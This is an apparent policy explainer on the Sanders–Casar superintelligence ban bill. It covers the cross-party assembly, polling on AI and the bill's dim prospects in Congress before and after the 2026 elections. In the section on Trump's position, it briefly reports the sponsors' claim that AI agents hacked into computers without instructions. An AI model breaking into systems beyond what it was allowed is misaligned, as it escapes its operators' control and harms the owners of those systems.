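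The announced speakers had little in common politically. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed Casar, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The list also included Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, and who wants Congress to protect children online. Superintelligence was one of several worries for many of these people, and probably not the main one for some.

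The conference came at a good moment for its organizers. Jacob Coxon, who was also due to speak, had announced the week before that he had resigned from Anthropic over safety. On the Monday, AI stocks fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). Trump, though, wanted AI development to speed up, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026).

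Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", not a progressive or conservative issue. He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping and challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that oppose candidates who want strict rules. He said he would introduce the bill the following week.

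Bannon spoke next, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). He said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But he wanted the United States to cut China off from every part of its AI industry before turning to rules at home. The reports describe two separate speeches and mention no joint statement, although headlines described the two men as uniting or sharing a stage.

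### Did Bannon endorse the bill?

The bill's text wasn't out yet when Bannon spoke at the assembly, so he could not have endorsed it. He didn't endorse the general plan either, and told the audience that Congress would take too long to slow AI down. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. If he believes that, he has little reason to campaign for a bill, especially one that would start by setting up a new department.

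Bannon publicly supported an earlier proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban the construction of new data centers, The Jerusalem Post reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. That makes his lack of an endorsement in September a little more telling, though he may not have been asked.

Executive action would be faster than a law, but it could not do most of what the bill does. A president cannot create a Cabinet department or a new crime by order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him that power. An order to halt private AI development would face the same problem unless it rested on an existing law.

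Some existing laws do apply to AI. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump canceled the order on his first day back in office. So Bannon's approach might produce export controls and reporting rules within weeks, but the next president could remove them just as quickly. It also depends on persuading Trump, who chose the voluntary White House Accord instead two weeks after the assembly.

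### AI populism on the left

AI populism sets ordinary people against the companies and billionaires who control the technology. Earlier in 2026, Casar said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists" who stand with working people (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). He thinks working people already suspect that AI will "make a few billionaires into trillionaires" and leave millions of others poorer, less safe and less free.

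Other Democrats have moved in the same direction. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, Stan reported. Representative Ro Khanna of California asked for something smaller, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call.

Not all left-wing populists believe in superintelligence, however. Axios pointed out that Sanders sided with the "doomers", who fear that very advanced AI could lead to a literal apocalypse, when he proposed the ban. Other critics of the industry think such talk is free advertising because it makes the companies' products sound almost magical, and they want politicians to focus on the harm AI does now. Such a critic might vote to tax OpenAI or stop its data centers and still consider a superintelligence ban a waste of time.

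### AI populism on the right

Bannon's complaints sound much like Casar's. Fortune (2026) described *War Room* repeatedly attacking AI companies for stealing copyrighted work and destroying jobs. AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns* reports that Bannon called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" in a broadcast criticizing the Trump administration's plans to spend billions on AI infrastructure. Just before the assembly, Bannon told Curi that "the Oligarchs" had lied from the start about the dangers.

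Bannon's concern about AI is long-standing. His show has for years had a transhumanism editor, who covers the idea of using technology to go beyond human limits, which many religious conservatives find repugnant. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon dismissed the right's feuds over its media personalities as "all noise" and talked about the fight he expected in the midterm elections.

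Unlike Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has a vote in Congress. In September 2025, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would require developers of the most advanced AI to have the Department of Energy test their models before release. Developers who refuse would be fined at least $1 million a day. Two months later, Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report how many workers they lay off because of AI.

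S. 2938 would require the Energy Department to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arrive. One of the options listed is nationalization, which is remarkable for a Republican senator's bill. The bill is still much weaker than a ban, since the department would only prepare the options and Congress would have to act on them.

### What the shared complaints support

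Sanders, Casar, Bannon and Hawley most clearly share a distrust of the AI companies. None of them would accept a company's word that its product is safe, which is a reason for some kind of outside control over AI but doesn't settle which kind. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also leaves this open. It opposes AI monopolies and bailouts and calls for broadly shared prosperity, which a socialist and a free-market conservative could both endorse while planning very different laws.

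Fear of job losses is only a limited reason to support the bill. An AI could replace most accountants and call center workers without exceeding people in most domains, so the bill's general definition of superintelligence would not stop a company from selling it. The pause would delay such systems, and the precursor ban might unintentionally cover some of them. But someone whose main worry is unemployment would get more from Sanders's wealth fund, which would pay them some money, or from Hawley's reporting rule, which would show how many jobs were being lost.

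The estimates of job losses are also shaky. In October 2025, Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation AI could do. ChatGPT's judgment is a questionable basis for legislation, and employers won't necessarily cut a job because AI can do its tasks.

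The fear of losing control of AI is closer to the bill's purpose, but Bannon's remark about supplicants and oligarchs is about the power of AI's owners. That concern can lead to breaking up the companies or taking a share of them, but only fear of the AI itself leads directly to a ban that applies to everybody.

### Where they part

Javaid and Huo's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes the two men's policy proposals as "far apart", which is fair, since they differ on at least four things.

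A new federal department would be hard for Bannon to accept. In 2017 he named the "deconstruction of the administrative state" as one of the Trump White House's main goals, meaning he wanted to shrink the agencies that write and enforce federal rules. The bill would create one of the most powerful such agencies in the country. Hawley has avoided this conflict by giving the work to an existing department.

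Sanders and Bannon may be less divided on public ownership. Two weeks before Sanders introduced his wealth fund bill, Trump told reporters he liked the idea of giving the public a "partnership" in AI and that it would be "a beautiful thing", Fortune reported. Bannon had no general objection to the government taking over a technology company in June 2025, when Trump was quarreling with Elon Musk and Bannon urged him to seize SpaceX. But Bannon wanted to punish one billionaire on national security grounds, while Sanders wants half the stock of every large AI company, regardless of who runs it.

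Sanders and Bannon disagree most deeply about China. Sanders wants a treaty with Xi, and Bannon wants to stop all trade in chips and AI technology with the Chinese Communist Party. Curi saw this split as evidence that the new alliance has limits.

The two positions are partly compatible. Bannon's embargo would slow China down during an American pause, and a government could also use it as pressure by offering to lift it once China accepted inspections. But Bannon seems to want separation from China for its own sake, and it is hard to imagine him welcoming the Chinese inspectors a treaty would bring into American data centers.

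They also disagree about why Trump hasn't acted. Sanders called the president's "ignorance" on AI "truly embarrassing" in the same speech where he asked Trump to negotiate a treaty. Bannon blames the technology companies, Reuters reported. He does so partly out of loyalty to an old ally, but it is also a sensible tactic for someone who wants an executive order, because it lets Trump change his mind without admitting a mistake.

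### The 2025 statement

Bannon had called for a ban on superintelligence eleven months before the assembly. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, asking for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and controllable.

More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, and the total later passed 100,000. They included:

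- the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell;
- Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
- Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the British businessman Richard Branson;
- Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan;
- Bannon and Glenn Beck.

The statement came before the Sanders–Casar bill, so signing it was not an endorsement of the bill. Some reports confuse the two, which is easy to do because both would ban something called superintelligence. The bill would ban it permanently, whereas the statement's ban could end.

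The statement and the bill also define superintelligence differently. The statement's introduction describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under the bill, a system only has to exceed human performance in most domains, and the ban on precursors covers much less capable systems. A model that outperformed every human mathematician, programmer and lawyer but was very bad at running a business or comforting a child might well meet the bill's definition, though not the statement's.

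Despite Beck's signature, The Blaze, the website he founded, published Haskins's column against the bill itself. Haskins has co-written several books with Beck, including one on the dangers of new technology.

An earlier open letter is another reason not to read too much into signatures. In March 2023 the same institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

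The Future of Life Institute wrote the 2025 statement, organized the assembly and paid for two of the polls below. The people who signed and spoke did so freely, so their agreement is real. But because one organization is behind so much of this activity, the statement, the declaration and the assembly are not three independent signs of a cross-party movement.

### What voters have told pollsters

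Press coverage cites no poll on the bill itself. The nearest evidence comes from broader surveys on AI. One accompanied the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and the institute had run another on advanced AI the previous autumn. Gallup and the Pew Research Center also asked about AI in 2025. The AP-NORC poll that Cappelletti cited in reporting on the bill was about the environment.

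| Poll | Date and sample | Who paid | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 19–20 February 2026; 1,004 likely voters | The institute | Which of two opposing statements about AI people preferred | More than 80% backed human oversight, rejected "fast-and-loose" development and wanted companies to answer for harm |
| AP-NORC | 2026; American adults | AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute | How much AI's environmental impact concerned people | 53% were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats behind much of the rise |
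| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | The institute | Whether and how developers should create superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until someone proves it safe and controllable; 5% preferred fast development with little regulation |
| Gallup | Spring 2025; 3,128 adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly | 80% said yes (88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans) |
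| Pew | June 2025; 5,023 adults | Pew | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited | 50% were more concerned (51% of Democrats, 50% of Republicans) |

Of these results, only the 64% figure is about anything like superintelligence, and that large majority combines two groups who would want different laws. People who answered "never" would presumably like a permanent ban, while some of those who answered "not until it is safe", the 2025 statement's position, would object to a ban with no provision for lifting it.

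The February poll has a more basic problem. It asked people to choose between pairs of statements, and the result depends on how attractive the institute made the alternative. If the other choice looked anything like "fast-and-loose development", it is surprising that anyone picked it. Sampling error is a small matter by comparison. For 1,004 people it is at most about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,004) ≈ 3 percentage points

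and a change of wording can easily move the answer by five times as much. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about the proposed six-month pause, mentioning that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for it, and 69% were in favor. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a more balanced question that spring and found 51% in favor and 25% against. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one, which is encouraging for Sanders, but 51% is a much less comfortable majority than 69%.

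Four in five people in Gallup's poll preferred rules for AI to speed. That result deserves more weight because Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had less reason to want it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the project to help the United States stay ahead of China in technology. The question didn't ask how much speed people would give up, and someone who would accept a month's delay for a safety test might not accept a pause of unknown length.

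The AP-NORC finding helps explain why data center bills have supporters on both sides, but it doesn't show whether voters favor or oppose a superintelligence ban. A person may worry about the electricity and water that data centers use and have no opinion about superintelligence, or even look forward to it.

Polling by party fits what Sanders said at the assembly. Republicans and Democrats were about equally uneasy about AI in 2025, and large majorities of both wanted safety rules. But when Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI well, 54% of Republicans said they did, compared with only 36% of Democrats. Republicans usually trust federal regulators less than Democrats do, so the most likely explanation is that Trump was president. Republican voters might therefore mind a Department of Artificial Intelligence less than conservative columnists do, though that could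 change under a Democratic president.

### From a general aim to this bill

Support for Sanders's best-known proposal, Medicare for All, also depended on how it was described. The plan would give every American government health insurance, and in January 2019 the health research organization KFF found that 56% were in favor. Support rose to 71% when interviewers said it would guarantee health insurance as a right, and fell to 37% when they said it would eliminate private insurance companies. Most Americans already had private insurance, and many didn't want to lose it.

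The AI bill has a similar weakness. People who tell pollsters that nobody should build superhuman AI are giving up something they have never had, but the bill's precursor ban might also take away chatbots they already use. Opponents have barely made this argument to the public, and they would surely do so if the bill came close to passing.

Gun control is a harder test because voters in two states had to decide on an actual law. Around 2016, roughly nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers. In November 2016, Maine voters rejected a measure to require the checks for most private sales, with 48% in favor, and Nevada voters approved one with just over 50%. Both campaigns had become arguments about details, such as whether a hunter could lend a rifle to a friend. Opponents of a bill that bans systems with a capacity to deceive humans would also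 have plenty of details to dispute.

Voters' support may also depend on whose bill it is. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a welfare policy. Liberal students supported even a harsh policy if they believed Democrats backed it, conservative students supported even a generous one if they believed Republicans did, and most denied that this had influenced them. None of the AI questions in the table names a politician. Once Republican voters hear that a ban comes from Sanders, some of the 79% who favor safety rules will probably decide that a ban isn't the kind of rule they wanted.

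Bannon could matter a great deal here, even though he has no vote in Congress. If he told his listeners to support a ban on superintelligence, the idea would stop looking like something only Democrats want. He has already signed a one-sentence statement supporting a ban. But he would have to back a particular bill, and his remarks at the assembly suggest he would want one that creates no new department and treats China as an enemy.

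How strongly people feel about AI is harder to judge than what they prefer. Weingarten and Garcia both told Curi before the assembly that they hoped AI would be a central issue in the midterms, and the Future of Life Institute declared victory afterwards (Kleinman, 2026, in *Statement*). But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and another of the assembly's announced speakers, had already lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after a campaign that centered on AI safety. One crowded primary doesn't prove much, especially as Leading the Future had campaigned against him, but his loss suggests that voters may agree with a candidate about AI and still vote for someone else.

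A better poll would be easy to run. It would describe the Sanders–Casar bill in two or three neutral sentences, including the permanent ban, the pause, the new department and the prison terms, and give the best argument on each side. Only half the respondents would be told who wrote the bill. I guess that a modest majority would support it when Sanders isn't named, and that the parties would differ widely when he is.

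## Why are the bill's odds poor in the Republican-led Congress?

Republicans control nearly every step the bill would have to clear before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in September and noted that lawmakers had struggled to agree on much narrower AI rules.

### Committee and the Senate's agenda

A new Senate bill normally goes to the committee that handles its main subject. A member of the majority party chairs each committee and decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Most bills never leave committee because the chair doesn't take them up.

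At least three Senate committees could claim jurisdiction over the bill. Commerce handles technology, and its chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, wants federal law to override state AI laws, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs usually handles new departments, and its chair, Rand Paul of Kentucky, is a libertarian who prefers closing departments to creating them. Judiciary handles new crimes. Its chair, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, is probably the most sympathetic of the three, since he has sponsored a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but that is a much milder measure than dissolving the companies.

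Senate rules would let Sanders try to bypass the committee by putting the bill straight on the calendar or offering it as an amendment to another bill. But the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, decides what the Senate takes up, and he can usually block amendments he doesn't want. A few laws let a single senator force a vote, but none of them covers AI. Sanders has used one to challenge arms sales to Israel, and in July 2025 he won the votes of 27 of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus.

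Thune might still allow a vote if he thought it would embarrass Democrats. In 2019 Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, brought up the Green New Deal for that reason. Forty-three members of the Democratic caucus voted "present", four voted no, and nobody voted yes. A similar vote on the superintelligence bill would probably do more harm than good.

### The votes

Most Senate bills need 60 votes for cloture, which ends debate. Republicans have held 53 seats in this Congress. The Democratic caucus has held 47, counting Sanders and another independent. In the House, the 2024 elections gave Republicans 220 seats and Democrats 215, though vacancies and special elections have since changed the numbers slightly. If every Democrat supported the bill, it would need this many Republicans:

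| Step | Votes needed | Democratic caucus | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Passage in the Senate | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Passage in the House | 218 | 215 | 3 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 47 | 20 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 215 | 75 |

Ohio and Florida also held special Senate elections in November, and the winners can take office before January. Two Democratic gains would cut the number of Republicans needed for cloture to 11, still far more than the bill could attract. Neither Josh Hawley nor Marsha Blackburn, the two Republican senators most active on the dangers of AI, appears to have endorsed the bill.

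A bill on a divisive subject can win 13 Republican votes in the Senate. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted for a gun safety law. But John Cornyn, a senior Republican, had helped write that law, McConnell supported it, and it left out the bans on particular weapons that many Democrats wanted. No Republican helped write the Sanders–Casar bill, and its main provision is a ban.

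The Senate can pass some budget bills with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A new crime with a 20-year sentence would almost certainly fail that test. Trump has urged Republicans to abolish the 60-vote rule, but even then the bill would need votes from four Republicans and a leader willing to bring it up.

### The House

Speaker Mike Johnson and his fellow Republicans control which bills reach the House floor. Members can force a vote without his approval if 218 of them sign a discharge petition.

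This has worked at least three times in about the past thirteen months. In November 2025, for example, four Republicans joined the Democrats to force a vote on a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the bill became law within days. In January 2026 the House used the same method to pass an extension of health insurance subsidies, with 17 Republicans in favor, but it stalled in the Senate. Both proposals had strong public support and the backing of nearly all Democrats.

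A petition would also come too late. A bill normally has to spend 30 legislative days in committee first, and a legislative day is roughly a day when the House meets. Members spent much of October campaigning, so the House has probably met on fewer than 30 days since the sponsors released the text.

### Four weeks

There are 20 weekdays from 7 December to the end of this Congress, including Christmas Day and New Year's Day. Members often leave for the holidays around 18 December, and if they leave that day, they will have ten weekdays.

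Overcoming determined opposition in the Senate would take about a week and a half, which is most of the time available. Opponents can force one cloture vote on whether to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. If Thune filed the first motion on a Monday, senators could vote on it on Wednesday, and up to 30 more hours of debate would follow. They would then have to repeat these steps for the bill itself. Congress also usually finishes its annual defense bill in December, and Thune will not put that aside for Sanders's bill.

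The president gets ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If the Act reached Trump after 22 December, those days would run past the end of this Congress. He could then block it by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

Sanders is short of time, but his bigger problem is a shortage of Republican support, especially from the president. Congress can pass major laws quickly. In October 2001 it passed the Patriot Act, a long and complicated antiterrorism law, within three days of its introduction. In November 2002, in the weeks after a midterm election, it created the Department of Homeland Security, the newest Cabinet department. But President George W. Bush had asked for that department in June and campaigned for it.

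### Trump's position

On 22 September, the day before the sponsors released the bill's text, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). That objection was to international control, so on its own it would leave room for a purely American law. But he also predicted that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and said he would not "stifle growth", which a pause on advanced AI would do.

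Trump doesn't seem to accept that AI poses a serious problem. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported that he repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that he also compared them to warnings about climate change, which he has long dismissed. Sanders told Cappelletti that Trump understands very little about the issue and is mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy. If Sanders is right about Trump's main worry, better evidence of danger may not change Trump's mind, especially as he sees AI as a race that the United States is winning.

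Trump's alternative is law enforcement by the Department of Justice, which he said would watch AI closely. Later that week, he said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). But prosecutors can only enforce existing laws, and no federal law forbids building a superintelligence. Existing law does forbid hacking, but it generally applies to people who intentionally break into a computer. Intent would be hard to prove against a company whose AI agents broke in without instructions, as the sponsors say happened over the summer.

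His decision to call all AI "super intelligence" creates a smaller problem for the sponsors. A court would still apply the bill's own definition, but if officials use the term for every chatbot, a "superintelligence ban" sounds like a ban on all of them. Casar will probably have to explain more often that the bill doesn't pause all AI.

Industry pressure has changed Trump's position only a little. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he rejected oversight while Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for it. A week later he signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary. He does sometimes reverse himself on technology. In 2020 he tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and in 2025 he refused to enforce a law that banned it. But even if he began to worry about superintelligence, he would probably choose something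 milder than a Sanders bill.

### What the talks with Xi produced

An agreement with China could have weakened the most common objection to the bill, that China would take the lead during an American pause. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing. They met again in Washington the week the bill was released.

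Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under "human control", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026). That is close to what Sanders wants, at least in words. The meeting produced three results on AI:

- a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported;
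- a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents;
- an agreement to use Trump's new name for the technology.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both reported an agreement to create an AI channel, but Mills wrote that the two sides had agreed only to discuss one. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting, which fits Mills's account.

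The US-China dialogue covers both the risks and the benefits of AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). None of the reports mentions a limit on what either country may build, or inspections to check compliance.

A channel could still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. AI diplomacy at that pace would be far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. For now, a Republican senator who opposes a pause because of China has no new reason to reconsider.

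### Democrats are divided too

Thirteen Republican votes would be enough only if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the bill, which is very unlikely. Press reports of the bill's release name no supporters in Congress besides Sanders and Casar. If only 30 members of the caucus voted for cloture, the bill would need 30 Republicans, more than half of the party's senators.

Many Democrats are worried about AI. In August, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding that OpenAI and Anthropic release information about their security failures, Common Dreams reported. But signing a letter asking for information is much easier than supporting prison terms and a ban. Casar's Progressive Caucus has nearly 100 members, so even if all of them voted for the bill, it would have fewer than half of the 218 votes it needs in the House.

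Democrats can call for controls on AI companies without supporting a permanent ban, because others in the party have their own plans. Cappelletti reported that potential presidential candidates had hurried to show they took AI seriously. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before the bill's release. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order the week before to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. In Congress, Elizabeth Warren has backed a pause on advanced AI, and Ro Khanna has asked for inspections and safety standards agreed with China.

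The Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer in the Senate and Hakeem Jeffries in the House, don't appear in the main reports on the bill, but their records suggest they would prefer something milder. In 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a plan for AI that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on research, along with some safety measures. In December 2025 Jeffries set up a commission on AI and made Josh Gottheimer one of its leaders. Gottheimer is a moderate whose AI safety bill relies on voluntary guidelines.

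Minority party leaders have little reason to spend time on a bill that can't pass and splits their members. They may also worry about Leading the Future, the political committee that campaigns against candidates who favor strict AI rules. Sanders is largely protected from that pressure because he is 85, has a safe seat and raises money from small donors.

### The data center bill

Sanders's earlier attempt to slow the industry shows how little support a bill like this gets. On 25 March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centers. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, he told reporters he feared Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes AI was already bringing. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) described the plan as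 already "facing heat in Congress".

Sanders was the only sponsor of Senate bill S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), at its introduction. It went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and press coverage mentions no vote on it since. The bill would stop work on any site used to develop or run AI at scale, and on other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. It would also stop upgrades to existing data centers.

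The moratorium would be very hard to end. Congress would first have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public and give communities a say over new data centers. Those data centers would also need union labor and could receive no government subsidies. One of the new laws would have to explicitly lift the moratorium. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would meet the condition on product approval, at least for advanced AI, but not most of the others.

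Data centers are in one respect a more promising subject for Sanders than superintelligence, because voters can see them being built and many blame them for higher electricity bills. Yet his data center plan had not attracted a second Senate sponsor by the day of its launch, so the newer superintelligence bill was unlikely to do much better.

### Milder bills have stalled as well

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Progress |
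|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | September 2025 | Make developers of the most advanced AI take part in federal testing | In Senate Commerce; no floor debate by June 2026 |
| American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, H.R. 5388 | September 2025 | Temporarily override certain state AI laws | In a dozen House committees |
| Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act, H.R. 9323 | June 2026 | Create a new department | No reported action |
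| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S. 5061 | July 2026 | Appears to concern national security | No reported action |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 2026 | Publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents | No reported action |

S. 2938, by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the most useful comparison because it deals with superintelligence and has a Republican author. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) if the department asked. After 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

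The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is less strict than its fines of at least $1 million a day make it seem. A developer could not release a model without taking part in the bill's evaluation program, but the text doesn't require the model to pass, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release it even after a terrible report. Even so, only one of the Commerce Committee's 28 members had signed on by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

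Less is known about S. 5061. Its official record, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), shows that it cites existing laws on classified information, critical infrastructure and the intelligence agencies. If the bill is meant to protect AI from foreign spies, it would probably have a better chance with Republicans than a bill about the dangers of AI itself. H.R. 9323, like the Sanders–Casar bill, would create a new department. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for it from either party.

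The Stop Rogue AI Act has the best prospects of these bills, though not necessarily this year. It has a Republican sponsor, and it doesn't force companies to do anything. The House often passes such bills by a quick procedure that needs two-thirds of the votes, and the Senate can pass them without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

Trump's allies have had trouble passing AI laws too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main tax and spending bill, although Cruz had fought for the ban. H.R. 5388 has a similar aim, and Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) lists its last action as referral to committees in December 2025. Republican control explains why a Sanders bill can't pass, but Congress has done little about AI in general because each party can block the other's plans and is divided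 about its own.

Congress can agree on narrow problems. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Cruz had sponsored it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Melania Trump had campaigned for it, and only two House members had voted against it. The images had identifiable victims, and the law cost AI developers very little. By contrast, many of the bills in the law firm Steptoe's August 2026 *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* had got no further than introduction.

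### Putting a number on it

Press coverage cites no numerical forecast for the bill, but past Congresses give a rough starting point. The two chambers number their bills in order, so S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 show that members had introduced about 16,000 bills by the time this one got its numbers. They introduced about as many in the previous Congress, and 274 became law:

274 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 1.7%

That is too high for this bill. Many successful bills rename post offices or extend existing programs, and most have support from the majority party. This one would create a Cabinet department and ban a technology that the president wants to speed up, and it has less than a month left. Its chance of becoming law in this Congress is probably well below one in a thousand, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of an AI disaster in December serious enough to change Trump's mind.

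## What could carry over into the Congress that starts in January 2027?

Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it with new bill numbers and a new list of cosponsors, and it would go back to committee. They would lose little by starting over, because the bill seems never to have left committee. They would also be reintroducing it in a Congress that Democrats control.

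### The new majorities

In the 3 November elections, Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans. Their caucus, which includes Sanders and one other independent, will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. By 2 December they had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races undecided (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). By 5 December they had 260, and only two runoffs in Louisiana remained. CBS News reported in *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* (2026) that Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker, called it the largest majority either party has held this century.

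If the whole Democratic caucus supported a bill, it would need this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic caucus | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Passage in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Passage in the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |

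Cloture, the vote to end debate, requires the support of 13 Republicans in the old Senate but only four in the new one. Trump's veto is now the bigger obstacle, since he will be president until January 2029. Democrats could change the Senate's rules to end debate with a simple majority, but that would only send the bill to Trump sooner.

The caucus is also unlikely to vote together on any bill Sanders writes. Eight of the nine Senate seats it gained are in states that Trump won in 2024, including Mississippi and Kansas. In the House, Democrats can lose about 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill, but they gained slightly more seats than that, many in districts that usually elect Republicans.

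Finding four Republican senators may be hard, because many of those who used to vote with Democrats are leaving. Susan Collins lost in November, Bill Cassidy and John Cornyn lost their primaries, and Thom Tillis is retiring. Of the 15 Republican senators who voted for the 2022 gun safety law, only Shelley Moore Capito, Lisa Murkowski and Todd Young will be in the new Senate.

### Leaders and committees

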